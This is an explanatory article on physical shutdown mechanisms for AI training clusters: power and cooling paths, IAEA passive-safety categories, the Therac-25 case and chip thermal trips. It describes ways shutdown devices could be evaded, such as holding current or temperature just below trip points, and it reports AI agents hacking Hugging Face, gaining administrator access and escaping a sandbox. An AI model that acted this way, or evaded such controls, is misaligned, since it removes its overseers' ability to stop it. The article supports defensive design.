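# Hardware tripwires and passive shutdown mechanisms for AI training clusters

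## What an AI training cluster is and why some want to stop it physically

Hardware tripwires and passive shutdown mechanisms are physical safeguards that would slow or stop a large group of AI chips without depending on the software that runs on them. Data centres already contain many devices that could serve as parts, such as fuses, which melt when too much current flows through them, and thermal cut-outs, which open a circuit when something overheats. Engineers install these to prevent fires, electric shocks and damage to equipment. A newer proposal is to install such devices, or specially designed ones, so that people can reliably stop an AI system that has become dangerous. A device that protects people and equipment well may still be useless for this purpose.

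An AI training cluster is a group of thousands of accelerators (chips, such as graphics processing units or GPUs, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models) connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes one in Wisconsin, where three buildings on 315 acres are to hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Each server has several GPUs, and each rack of servers has 72. During training, the model predicts the next small piece of text, software compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers, and this loop repeats trillions of times. The accelerators divide the work of each step and must exchange results before starting the next, so thousands of chips work and pause almost in unison.

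### From the grid to the chip

Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, and substation transformers lower the voltage. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the usual steps from there. A supply at, say, 35,000 volts is reduced to 415 volts and passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries and electronics that carries the load in an outage until backup generators start. Heavy conductors carry the power along the rows of racks. Power supplies in each rack convert the alternating current to direct current at 54 volts, and converters on each server tray lower the voltage further. The last converters, voltage regulators beside the accelerator, deliver roughly one volt at a very large current.

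*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of these parts at a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GPUs. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three main switchboards rated at about 3 megawatts each, for a total of sixty. The main switchboards feed smaller switchboards, which feed panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts, and the panels feed the racks. Cutting power to the whole site would require switching off all sixty main switchboards or cutting the supply where it enters the site.

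If power is cut upstream of the backup system at a conventional site, the batteries take over and the generators start, as in a blackout. A shutdown mechanism therefore has to sit downstream of the backup or disable it too. Some new sites have less backup. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company's Atlanta site has no generators or uninterruptible power supplies for its GPUs because the local grid is reliable enough, so losing the grid supply there should stop the accelerators.

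Other designs add energy storage. NVIDIA wants to distribute power inside the building as direct current at 800 volts, with capacitors near the racks and large batteries at the grid connection. The first 800-volt power rack is due to enter production in the second half of 2026, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production*. NVIDIA expects units that serve a whole row of racks in 2027, according to its *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. In the first version, according to StorageReview, the data storage, network switches, cooling and management systems stay on alternating current. A switch on the direct-current side of such a building could therefore cut power to the accelerators while the cooling pumps kept running, which would be gentler than cutting power to the whole hall.

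### Carrying the heat out

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. One GPU of the type at the Meta site can draw 1.2 kilowatts, and a rack at Microsoft's Atlanta site draws about 140 kilowatts, as much as seventy domestic fan heaters. Air alone cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators pipe liquid coolant to the chips.

The liquid flows through a cold plate that sits directly on the accelerator. CoolIT Systems' *Understanding Liquid Cooling* describes the plate as a block of copper or another conductive material with channels inside. Warm coolant leaves the rack for a coolant distribution unit, which pumps it through a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates that separate the coolant from the building's water. Heat passes through the metal, and Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) notes that the two liquids never mix. The building's water loop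 then carries the heat to a chiller plant or to the open air. In Wisconsin, the loop runs to banks of cooling fins outside, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, blow the heat away. Meta's site is an older type of building without this water loop, so special racks beside the computing racks transfer heat from the liquid to the air in the hall.

Cooling also needs power. Meta's planners set aside 300 kilowatts of each 3-megawatt switchboard for it, but actual demand exceeded that for short periods in summer. Loss of coolant can also physically stop a cluster, because a chip that cannot shed its heat has to slow down or switch off.

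### What software can command

Most of the equipment on both routes contains firmware, low-level code stored on a device that runs its basic functions and that its maker or owner can usually update. Accelerators, power supplies and cooling units all have it. Each server also has a management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board with its own firmware and usually its own network connection. It keeps running on standby power when the server is off. An operator with the right password can use it from anywhere to read temperatures, set fan speeds, install new firmware and turn the server off or on. This makes it the obvious tool for stopping a machine remotely, but it can also be used to start the machine again.

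Software controls much more than individual servers. At the Meta site, when a switchboard or panel approaches its rating, a control program lowers the power limit of every accelerator it feeds. Ardestani and colleagues found that letting each rack manage itself did not work, because a few slow chips hold up the entire job. A Microsoft program gives GPUs extra work during lulls to keep the site's power demand level, and Supermicro sells a single program that manages everything from the servers to the cooling towers outside. Software can therefore already slow a cluster, heat it, cool it and turn it off, but it cannot control the copper, the pipes, switches that can only be operated by hand, or protective parts that work by melting or bending.

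Some part of a cluster this large is always failing, so training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training from which the run can restart. After a crash, the operator loads the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since. An emergency stop therefore loses much less work than it might seem to, and it is also much less final, because cutting the power does not delete the checkpoint. Microsoft keeps the Wisconsin cluster's data in a separate storage and computing facility, and anyone with a checkpoint and enough accelerators elsewhere can continue the run.

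A sudden stop can also harm the power grid outside the site. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that thousands of GPUs can sit idle together while a checkpoint finishes, which lowers the site's demand. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) lists checkpoints and shutdowns among the events that cut GPU power from peak to idle within milliseconds, and warns that such steep changes can damage transformers and generators on the wider grid. A device that cut demand by 150 megawatts at once would need the grid operator's agreement, or enough on-site energy storage to make the drop more gradual.

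### The case for a stop that software does not control

Most safeguards on AI systems today are programs that monitor what a model does, withhold permissions, or end a run when an alert arrives. Their commands pass through other software and firmware before the power is cut. If any of those components is faulty, or an intruder has changed it, the command fails. Physical safeguards are attractive because they depend on fewer components.

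Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, made this argument in September 2025 at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara, in a keynote listed as *Agents, Architecture, and Alignment*. The fullest account is The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. Ho said that safety work was mostly in software and was based on the assumption that the hardware was secure and would behave correctly. "It assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware," he said. He said he was not claiming that the plug could no longer be pulled, but he called the models "really devious" and said that, as a hardware engineer, he wanted to make sure it could be.

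That is a worry about the future, and The Next Platform reports no case from Ho of a model that had prevented its own shutdown. He asked for kill switches in the orchestration fabric (the layer that assigns work across a cluster), sensors in the chips to detect abnormal patterns of computation and memory use, and protected areas of the processor to enforce safety policies. All of these need power, signals and working logic, whereas a passive device such as a fuse acts through its own physical properties and needs none of them. However, Ho's sensors could detect something about the computation itself, while a fuse responds only to current.

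### What a physical stop would have changed in 2026

Events soon strengthened the argument. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models reached real outside systems during tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that those three companies blamed misconfigured test environments. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, still in training, contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. Since July, members of Congress have proposed laws to require kill switches.

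The July break-in is poor evidence that clusters need a physical off switch. OpenAI did not know about it until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then the agents had already run code inside Hugging Face's production systems, and cutting power in OpenAI's buildings could not undo that. A device that trips automatically on heat or current would probably have done no better, since an agent attacking a website uses its chips in much the same way as an agent doing its assigned exercise. The device might also have been in the wrong place, because running a finished model can take far fewer machines working in sync than training one.

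Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports OpenAI's own estimate that its monitoring has improved enough that it would now have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, an ordinary shutdown command would have had ample time to work, and a physical stop would have mattered only if the command failed.

There is some reason to think it could fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it more strongly, saying in remarks that appear in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI had lost control of a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure. Administrators can typically order a shutdown, and they can often cancel one too.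 Having that access is very different from using it to stay switched on, but it makes Ho's concern harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

The September incident is the better argument for hardware. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the sequence from OpenAI's report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the model's first successful message to the chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. According to Axios, OpenAI's stated procedure gives responders 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false before they must pause the activity. If that rule already applied on 20 September, they exceeded the limit by about two hours.

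A timer wired to cut the power unless someone cancelled the alert might have ended the run in that same half-hour, but it could not have recalled the messages sent in the first 12 minutes. The run ended without resistance when people finally gave the order by ordinary means. An automatic step in software had failed, and a well-tested software stop might have worked as well as a physical one.

Cutting the power has a clear advantage over telling an agent to stop, because a model without electricity cannot use its tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use them. But a program that the agent has already started on somebody else's computer will keep running after the power is cut. Size is another difficulty. Axios writes, "There's no single plug to pull." Microsoft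 is linking its sites so that they can work as one system, and a stop in one building may leave the others running.

Whether physical safeguards are worth fitting to AI clusters depends on what the available devices do to the power, cooling or chips, what could trigger them, and whether operators would keep them connected and correctly set. Finding a trigger may be difficult, since the agents in July were doing nothing a thermometer would obviously detect. Ardestani and colleagues at Meta consider unused power capacity a greater loss than the electricity bill, and a safeguard that stops a cluster by mistake leaves all of its capacity unused.

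## What makes a safeguard passive, and what makes it a tripwire

The most careful definition of "passive" comes from the nuclear industry, where designers in the 1980s used the word inconsistently. In 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gathered specialists in Sweden to agree on what it should mean. The resulting document, the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), defines a passive component as one that "does not need any external input to operate". According to the IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the 1991 document is still the most common reference for classifying passive equipment.

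A safety device has a normal state and a safe state. To move to the safe state, it needs a trigger (such as a signal or a rise in temperature), energy to make the change, and a way to stay there afterwards. A device is passive if it supplies all three itself, and active if any of them must come from outside. In a fuse, excess current heats a thin metal link until it melts, and the gap remains until somebody fits a new fuse. The current comes from the grid, but the fuse needs no separate supply because this is the same current it is there to interrupt.

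### The IAEA's four categories

The specialists found that devices differed in degree, so they defined four categories, from the most passive to the least.

- Category A devices have no outside signal, no outside power or force, no moving parts and no moving fluid. The metal cladding around nuclear fuel is an example, because it holds in radioactive material simply by being there.
- Category B devices may contain moving fluid, as long as only the heat and pressure within the system move it. A heat exchanger in a pool of water can cool a reactor in this way without a pump, since warm water rises and cooler water takes its place.
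- Category C devices may also have moving mechanical parts, but still no outside signal or power. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure behind it overcomes the spring.
- Category D devices may use an outside signal to start an action that then completes itself. The IAEA calls this "passive execution/active initiation". Its examples include control rods that drop into a reactor under gravity when an automatic circuit releases them.

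Category D also requires the energy to come from a store such as a battery or compressed gas, not from the mains. The only active parts allowed are controls, instruments and valves, and a valve that starts the action must work in a single movement. A person may not start the action. The IAEA's 2023 definition is looser here, since it allows a passive system to be "automatically or manually initiated". A spring-driven switch released by a person pressing a button therefore fails the 1991 test but may pass the later one.

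The important boundary for an AI cluster is between categories C and D. A device in categories A to C responds to a physical condition, and nobody can send it a command. A category D device acts on a signal, so someone could keep it from acting by blocking the signal or set it off by forging one.

A shutdown mechanism that needs power is a smaller problem in an AI cluster than in a nuclear reactor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so a plant that loses electricity still has to be cooled, whereas accelerators stop computing when they lose power. If the mechanism shares the accelerators' power supply, a blackout may disable it but will also stop the accelerators. The danger is that the mechanism's own supply fails, or that someone cuts it, while the accelerators keep running.

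Passive devices can also be unreliable. Some of the specialists did not want to count check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, as passive because they doubted that the valves worked well enough. The group decided to classify devices by how they operate and to judge reliability separately. The IAEA warns that passive devices can still break and that people can deliberately interfere with them. It adds that active designs allow much more precise control. Passive devices can also be awkward to test, since the only complete test of a fuse destroys it.

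### Fail-safe and free of software

"Passive", "fail-safe" and "independent of software" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The IAEA calls a device fail-safe with respect to a given failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. The failure has to be named because a device can be fail-safe against one failure but not another. A device that needs a backup to reach a safe condition after the failure does not qualify.

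Some relays use an electromagnet to hold a switch closed. When the magnet loses current, a spring opens the switch and the equipment stops. This makes the relay fail-safe against a broken wire or a dead power supply. But in ordinary use, something outside the relay has to signal it to open by interrupting the current, so the relay is not passive. It is also not fail-safe against every fault, because the spring cannot open contacts that a surge has welded together.

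A bimetal switch contains two bonded metals that expand at different rates, so it bends and opens as it warms. It is passive because it needs no signal or power supply. Its contacts can weld together, as the relay's can, and the switch will then carry current however hot it gets.

A device is independent of software if no program or firmware has to run correctly for it to act. For example, a circuit built from fixed logic gates can compare a temperature reading with a limit and cut the power when the reading exceeds it. An intruder who rewrote all the firmware in the building could not change the circuit's wiring. The circuit is still active, because it needs power and a sensor reading to work.

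A passive device that contains no software is still vulnerable to software that controls the conditions around it. An attacker who took over the program that sets the accelerators' power limits at Meta's site could keep the current just below the level at which a fuse melts, so that a dangerous run would continue slightly more slowly. They could also raise the current until the fuse melts and cuts power to a healthy run.

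### What sets the device off

Whether a device is passive depends on what it needs in order to work. Terms such as "tripwire" and "kill switch" describe what triggers it or what it then does.

A tripwire acts only when a chosen warning condition occurs, which may never happen. A dead-man switch stops the equipment unless someone keeps confirming that all is well. Its major advantage is that its designer doesn't have to know in advance what danger will look like, as the designer of a tripwire does. In a simple dead-man switch, the power for a group of GPUs passes through a switch on a mechanical timer that a person has to reset once a week. If the people with access cannot or will not reset it, the power goes off.

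The obvious weakness is that staff may reset the timer when they shouldn't. OpenAI's staff, who learned of July's break-in a week late, would have reset a weekly timer in good faith. And if an AI system escaped control just after a reset, the power would stay on for nearly seven days, even if everyone noticed at once and refused to reset the timer again. A shorter interval reduces that delay but makes it more likely that a holiday or a lost key will stop a healthy run.

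A kill switch acts only when someone decides to use it, so it depends on somebody noticing the danger and being willing to act. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities, calls this an off-switch and points out that some systems do jobs, such as driving, that something else must take over before a shutdown.

An interlock prevents operation unless a required condition is met. A microwave oven, for example, will not start with its door open. Song and colleagues describe chips that could block a job that fails an authentication check, which would be an interlock on computation. An interlock can act before a run begins, whereas a tripwire usually reacts to something already under way.

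Throttling slows a training run but doesn't stop it. A cluster running at half speed would take about twice as long to train a model, which gives people time to investigate.

In AI policy, "tripwire" often has a different meaning. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses it for an ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to have strong protections in place or else delay the model. One of the six he proposes is the ability to advise a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This kind of tripwire depends on people to test the model for the ability and then carry out the commitment, rather than on a circuit that opens by itself. A company could combine the two kinds by promising to install hardware stops once a model crosses one of these thresholds.

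Karnofsky also asks that every tripwire be connected to a plausible threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. The same requirement makes sense for hardware. Electricians can choose a fuse's rating because they know how an overloaded cable catches fire. Anyone using a fuse as an AI tripwire has to explain why a dangerous model would make the current rise.

### Six devices that are hard to classify

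The IAEA wrote its categories for reactors and did not classify the devices below, so placing them in those categories takes some judgement. Their details also vary between products.

| Device | Passive? | Fail-safe? | Free of software? | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Yes, category C | Yes if the link cracks with age; no if someone fits too high a rating | Yes | Tripwire for excess current |
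| Breaker with an electronic trip unit | No; category D at best | Often not: if the unit dies, the breaker may stay closed | Not if the unit runs firmware | Tripwire for excess current |
| Chip's thermal trip | No; it needs the chip's power and a signal | Yes if the chip loses power; a dead sensor may go unnoticed | Yes if the logic and set point are fixed in hardware | Tripwire for heat |
| Emergency power-off button | No under the 1991 criteria; possibly under the 2023 definition | Only if a broken wire also cuts the power | Usually | Kill switch |
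| Mechanical timer | Yes, category C, if a wound spring drives it | Yes if the operator is absent; no if the gears jam | Yes | Dead-man switch |
| Cryptographic licence circuit, which lets a chip run only with a valid digital permit | No; it needs power and a signal | Yes if no permit arrives; no if a fault leaves it stuck on "allow" | Only if fixed logic checks the permit | Dead-man switch, or a throttle if it only slows the chip |

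The fuse could arguably go in category A, because it has no moving parts in the ordinary sense. But the most similar device on the IAEA's list is the rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts under excess pressure, and the IAEA puts it in category C. The breaker's category depends on its energy supply. A spring opens the contacts, and category D allows that kind of stored energy, but a breaker whose trip unit needs mains power to release the spring would fall outside all four categories.

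The timer needs no outside input to trip, since a person winds it only to postpone the trip. The size of the load is more of a problem, because a 3-megawatt switchboard at 415 volts carries about 4,000 amperes, far too much for a clockwork switch. The timer would have to interrupt the current to a relay, which would release a large spring-driven breaker. The timer supplies the relay's signal, so the assembly still trips without outside help, but it has more parts that can stick.

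The licence circuit is the least passive device in the table and in one respect the most promising, because it can withhold computation itself, chip by chip. However, somebody has to issue the permits, probably with ordinary computers, so even a circuit with no software would rely on software elsewhere to decide which runs get a permit.

### The argument for independence from software

Several of these devices are active but still attractive, because they would keep working if the cluster's software were faulty or hostile. The argument for requiring at least one such stop has four premises.

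1. A stop command that passes through faulty or altered software will fail.
2. Whatever makes the system dangerous may disable the software stop at the same time.
3. A device that does not use that software will still work.
4. Something will set the device off when the system is dangerous, whether a physical condition, a person or an expired timer.

If all four hold, a cluster with only software stops has a gap in its protection that hardware can fill.

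The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is an unusually good test case. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and circuits that monitored the electron beam independently of the computer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL gave more of this work to software in the new machine and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware.

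In March 1986 an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets, but a bug made the program miss changes during most of that time. The turntable moved to the position for electrons while other settings stayed as they were for X-rays, and the program did not check whether they matched. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who also died.

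Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked into his own Therac-20. Whenever new students started using it, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. He found that the students were editing the settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits set off the same bug that had killed patients in Texas. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug caused only blown fuses and tripped breakers.

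That is strong evidence that one fault can both create a danger and defeat the software's protection against it, and that separate hardware can keep working despite such a fault. On the Therac-25, the same program set up the beam and was supposed to confirm that the setup was safe. AECL's own analysis had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure. After an earlier overdose, the company told customers that changes to the machine had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". After another overdose in January 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. AECL then added several hardware protections, including a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong.

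However, that circuit was electronic and needed power and a signal from a radiation detector, as some of the Therac-20's protection presumably did too. The case supports making a safeguard independent of software, but it provides little evidence on whether the safeguard should also be passive.

The Therac-25 case also gives little support to the premise that something will set the device off. AECL's new circuit measured radiation, which was what injured the patients, whereas a fuse in a cluster measures current, which is not itself the danger. The Therac-25's bug also did not adapt to the hardware around it, while a capable AI system might learn what trips a device and avoid doing it.

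The hardware in Chicago also hid the bug. It protected patients so well that nobody found the bug until after the deaths in Texas, although the fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine. AECL had meanwhile reused routines from the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, without the hardware that had made their faults harmless. An operator who treats every unexplained trip in a cluster as a nuisance and just resets the device could miss the same kind of warning.

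Leveson and Turner object to blaming the accidents on a single bug. AECL had tested and documented the software poorly, and it was slow to respond to reports from clinics. Thirty years later, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that software still often replaced hardware backups and often controlled those that remained. She also argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. The program does what its designers specified, but the specification is wrong. Hardware can have the same flaw, as when a fuse melts at exactly its rated current but the rating has nothing to do with the danger.

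Ashby's Law, a principle from control theory cited by Song and colleagues, suggests that this error would be easy to make. It holds that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls for any guarantee of safety to be possible. A fuse is far simpler than an AI model. It can still carry out a stop, because cutting the power works the same way whatever the model was doing, but it is much less suited to deciding when a stop is needed.

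### When the hardware is wrong

Hardware errors are also harder to correct after installation. A manufacturer can quickly send new firmware to every accelerator on a site. If a wrong threshold is permanently built into the silicon, the operator of Meta's site would have to replace up to 83,000 GPUs or accept the error.

The Therac-25's repairs only partly fit this objection. Four days after the second accident in Tyler, AECL offered a quick physical remedy, telling clinics to take the cap off the cursor-up key and tape the switch beneath it open. The full repairs took years. Leveson and Turner quote a final safety report in which all the hardware changes were expected by the middle of 1989 and the last software updates several months later. The software was therefore the slower of the two, although there were only eleven machines to visit.

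A device's location affects how easily operators and intruders can change it. An electrician can replace a fuse or a timer during ordinary maintenance, but nobody can rewire a finished chip. Designers could make a chip's set point adjustable, but then anyone who gained access to the setting could raise it until the device never tripped. A setting that someone can change only with a key at the switchboard is slower to correct than one in firmware, but much harder for an intruder on the network to change.

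## Thermal protection on chips, servers and cooling loops

Almost every chip in a training cluster already has a thermal trip, which turns the chip off before heat destroys it. Software or firmware carries out most of the milder measures that come first, so a trip that works without software usually acts only after those measures have failed.

### From the first warning to the shutdown

Thermal protection begins with sensors inside the chip, small circuits whose voltage changes with temperature. Other circuits convert the voltage to a number and compare it with several set points. At the lowest, the operator gets a warning or the chip starts throttling, which means it slows its clock to do fewer operations per second and give off less heat. If the temperature keeps rising to a higher set point, the chip shuts down.

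Network switch chips pass data between accelerators, and a training run stalls without them. NVIDIA's manual for its Spectrum-4 switch chip gives three temperature thresholds. At 105°C, the management software only issues a warning (the manual also gives 100°C for this step). At 120°C, the switch's firmware shuts the chip down. If the firmware fails, the chip shuts itself down at 130°C. NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual* lists the same stages for its Quantum switch chips.

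The 130°C stage is close to what Ho wanted from hardware, since it works even when firmware has failed, but it isn't passive because it needs a sensor reading and the chip's own power. Some switches may lack such a stage. For the LS10, an older chip that connects GPUs to each other, NVIDIA (2023) lists only a warning and a shutdown by the switch's management system.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs report how many degrees remain before a limit and give their other set points relative to it. NVIDIA's *Runbook*, a guide for data-centre staff, gives an offset of −2 for the H100, a widely used training chip, so the hardware starts to slow the chip about 2°C past the limit. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, a user converts the offsets of one unnamed GPU into temperatures but cautions that the reading may be slightly off. Another thread, *Power consumption of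 GPUs does not go above 100W*, shows ordinary temperatures for a 400-watt GPU, which its power rating suggests is probably an A100, the H100's predecessor. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page, A100s in one of its servers can reach 85°C and start throttling when the room is warmer than 28°C.

| Chip | First stage | Second stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-4 and Quantum switch chips | 105°C: warning only | 120°C: firmware shuts the chip down | 130°C: chip shuts itself down |
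| LS10 switch chip | 102°C: warning only | 105°C: management system shuts the chip down | None listed |
| Unnamed GPU with a 90°C limit | Above 90°C: software throttles | Above 92°C: hardware throttles | Above 97°C: shutdown |
| Unnamed 400-watt GPU | 85°C: maximum operating temperature | 89°C: slowdown | 92°C: shutdown |

On these two GPUs, the hardware slowdown and shutdown temperatures are only 3 to 5°C apart, so any extra device meant to trip between them would have to be very accurate.

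The CPUs in the same servers have their own thermal trip. Supermicro describes it as "a pure hardware control in the CPU" that shuts down the whole system, while the management controller only records the event. An intruder who rewrote the controller's firmware could erase the record but probably could not prevent the shutdown.

### Where software can still intervene

An intruder who wanted a training run to continue would have little reason to disable the thermal trip, because the chips could then burn out and stop the run. It would be easier to keep the chips just below the trip temperature, using the software that controls clock speeds, power limits, fans and coolant. According to a reply in the forum thread *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature*, operators can set a GPU's target temperature from the command line, within limits that the GPU allows.

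Software can also heat chips by accident. *Working with GPUs* (vineethac, 2026) describes several eight-GPU servers that began to overheat and throttle in stress tests after a routine firmware upgrade to their management controllers. The GPUs had no faults.

In some clusters, an AI system now helps control the coolant. In a press release, Phaidra (2026), a company that sells such systems, says that an ordinary controller reacts only after the coolant warms, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent reads each rack's power use and sends new set points to the coolant distribution unit before the heat arrives. The company claims that this cuts temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent, and it is extending the agent across the liquid-cooled sites of CoreWeave, a cloud provider. If the agent works as described, it makes thermal trips rarer and gives software considerable influence over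 whether they happen.

Monitoring software has gaps too. NVIDIA's *Runbook* describes a program that takes a server out of service when a GPU passes its slowdown point. The program reads each GPU's threshold from a file and skips any GPU whose number is missing, logging the omission but raising no alarm. Deleting one number would disable the check for that GPU, but not the slowdown in its hardware. Monitoring can also be too slow. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that training can make power and heat jump in under a millisecond, while throttling responds to smoothed readings and misses the worst peaks. The damage from those peaks builds up gradually.

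On some products, a setting can turn off the automatic shutdown. NVIDIA's *Thermal Shutdown* covers Orin and Thor, two chips for vehicles. In their standard configuration, an overheating chip only notifies a safety manager and keeps running. A developer who wants automatic shutdown has to delete one property from a configuration file and rebuild it. An overheating chip then signals a separate power-management chip to cut its supply, and a second temperature sensor serves as a backup. Automatic shutdown is probably off by default because a car can't safely lose its computer at speed. This is not a data-centre default, and it doesn't show that anyone ships training GPUs with the shutdown disabled. But a buyer can't tell from the phrase "hardware shutdown" whether a configuration file can disable it.

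### How quickly a chip heats without coolant

A chip that loses its coolant heats up at a rate that depends on its power and its heat capacity, which is the energy needed to warm it by one degree. If no heat escapes:

heating rate = power ÷ heat capacity

Suppose an accelerator gives off 1,000 watts into a cold plate containing half a kilogram of copper. Warming a kilogram of copper by one kelvin (K), or one degree Celsius, takes about 385 joules, so warming the plate by 1 K takes about 193 joules. At 1,000 watts, the plate warms by about 5.2 K per second. If the chip normally runs 40 K below its trip temperature, it reaches that temperature in about eight seconds.

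The calculation treats the chip and copper plate as one mass at a uniform temperature. The silicon is hotter than the copper, so it reaches its set point earlier than calculated, and hot transistors leak more current, which adds heat. Other omissions make the estimate too short, because coolant trapped in the plate absorbs some heat, more escapes through the circuit board, and throttling reduces the power before the margin runs out.

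Measured times are longer, mostly because the chips in the tests were smaller. For *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2017), Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both coolant pumps on a rack of 14 servers. At full load, the most powerful CPUs, rated at 160 watts, began to throttle after 23 seconds with coolant at 45°C and after 34 seconds with coolant at 20°C. At a quarter of full load, the times were 56 and 82 seconds respectively.

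Those results can be used to check the formula. With the warmer coolant, the chip normally ran at about 61°C and throttled at 87°C, a margin of 26 K. The coolant carried away 105 watts, three quarters of the chip's total heat of about 140 watts. Assuming half a kilogram of copper, the formula predicts that the chip would throttle after 36 seconds. It actually throttled after 23, perhaps because its cold plate was lighter or because the silicon heated ahead of the metal. Leakage added only 6 percent to the chip's power at full load, too little to explain the difference. The formula is therefore roughly right, though in this case it overestimated the time.

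ASHRAE, the engineering society for heating and cooling, contrasts the roughly 30 seconds in such tests with the 5 to 10 minutes that air-cooled servers typically take to warm up. It cautions that chips have become much more powerful since the tests and need further study. Refrigeration and Aircon's *The intricate objectives of ASHRAE's work statement 1972* describes a project that includes about 30 new tests, including tests of complete and partial pump failures. In a brief promoting its own cooling controls, Supermicro (2026) claims that even a minor disruption in flow can cause throttling or hardware failure "in seconds".

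*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a more optimistic figure in its simulation, assuming that an eight-GPU server has a heat capacity of 12,000 joules per kelvin, including all its metal and water. With eight 1,000-watt GPUs, the 40 K margin would last a minute. But once the pumps stop, much of that water sits in pipes where it can't absorb the chips' heat. The real time for a modern accelerator is probably well under a minute, and it shrinks as operators use warmer coolant. SlashGear's *Nvidia's New Data Centers Run Way Hotter Than You'd Expect* reports that NVIDIA's newer design takes in coolant at 45°C.

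Cutting off the coolant would be an unreliable way to stop a cluster. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues turned off the pumps, throttling held the chip's temperature steady, and the servers kept running, though very slowly, until the pumps were turned back on. Air was still removing some of the heat in those servers. In a design without fans, throttling might not be enough, and the chips would then shut down.

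Operators also try to prevent this failure. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues switched off only one of the two pumps, the flow fell by about a third and the chip warmed by less than 1°C. They recommend connecting the pumps to an uninterruptible power supply. Someone trying to stop a cluster through its cooling would have to disable every spare pump and backup power supply.

### Leak detection and automatic power cuts

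Current liquid-cooled racks cut their own power when they leak. This may be the closest thing an AI cluster has to an automatic physical stop, although its purpose is to keep coolant away from live electronics. NVIDIA's documentation for its Mission Control software describes how the response in 72-GPU racks depends on the size of the leak.

- If a sensor in a compute tray (one of the shelf-like servers in the rack) detects liquid, the tray's management controller starts a shutdown timer. For a leak in a tray of network switches, Mission Control sends the command to power it off.
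- Sensing ropes and spot sensors along the pipes detect leaks elsewhere in the rack. If Mission Control learns of the leak first, it immediately turns off the direct current from the rack's power supplies. The building management system, a separate set of computers that runs the site's plant, opens the rack's circuit breakers and closes its coolant valves in both directions.
- For a leak that affects a whole row, the building management system cuts power to every rack in the row and shuts down the coolant distribution unit.

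These steps need no human approval, so operators already accept that an automatic system may stop 72 or more GPUs. A physical condition triggers the response, but every later step is active. The two systems exchange messages through a customer-supplied server, and each normally sends a heartbeat message every five seconds. Forged messages might therefore turn off a healthy row, and blocked messages might delay the response to a real leak. NVIDIA recommends protecting the message server with a firewall and encryption.

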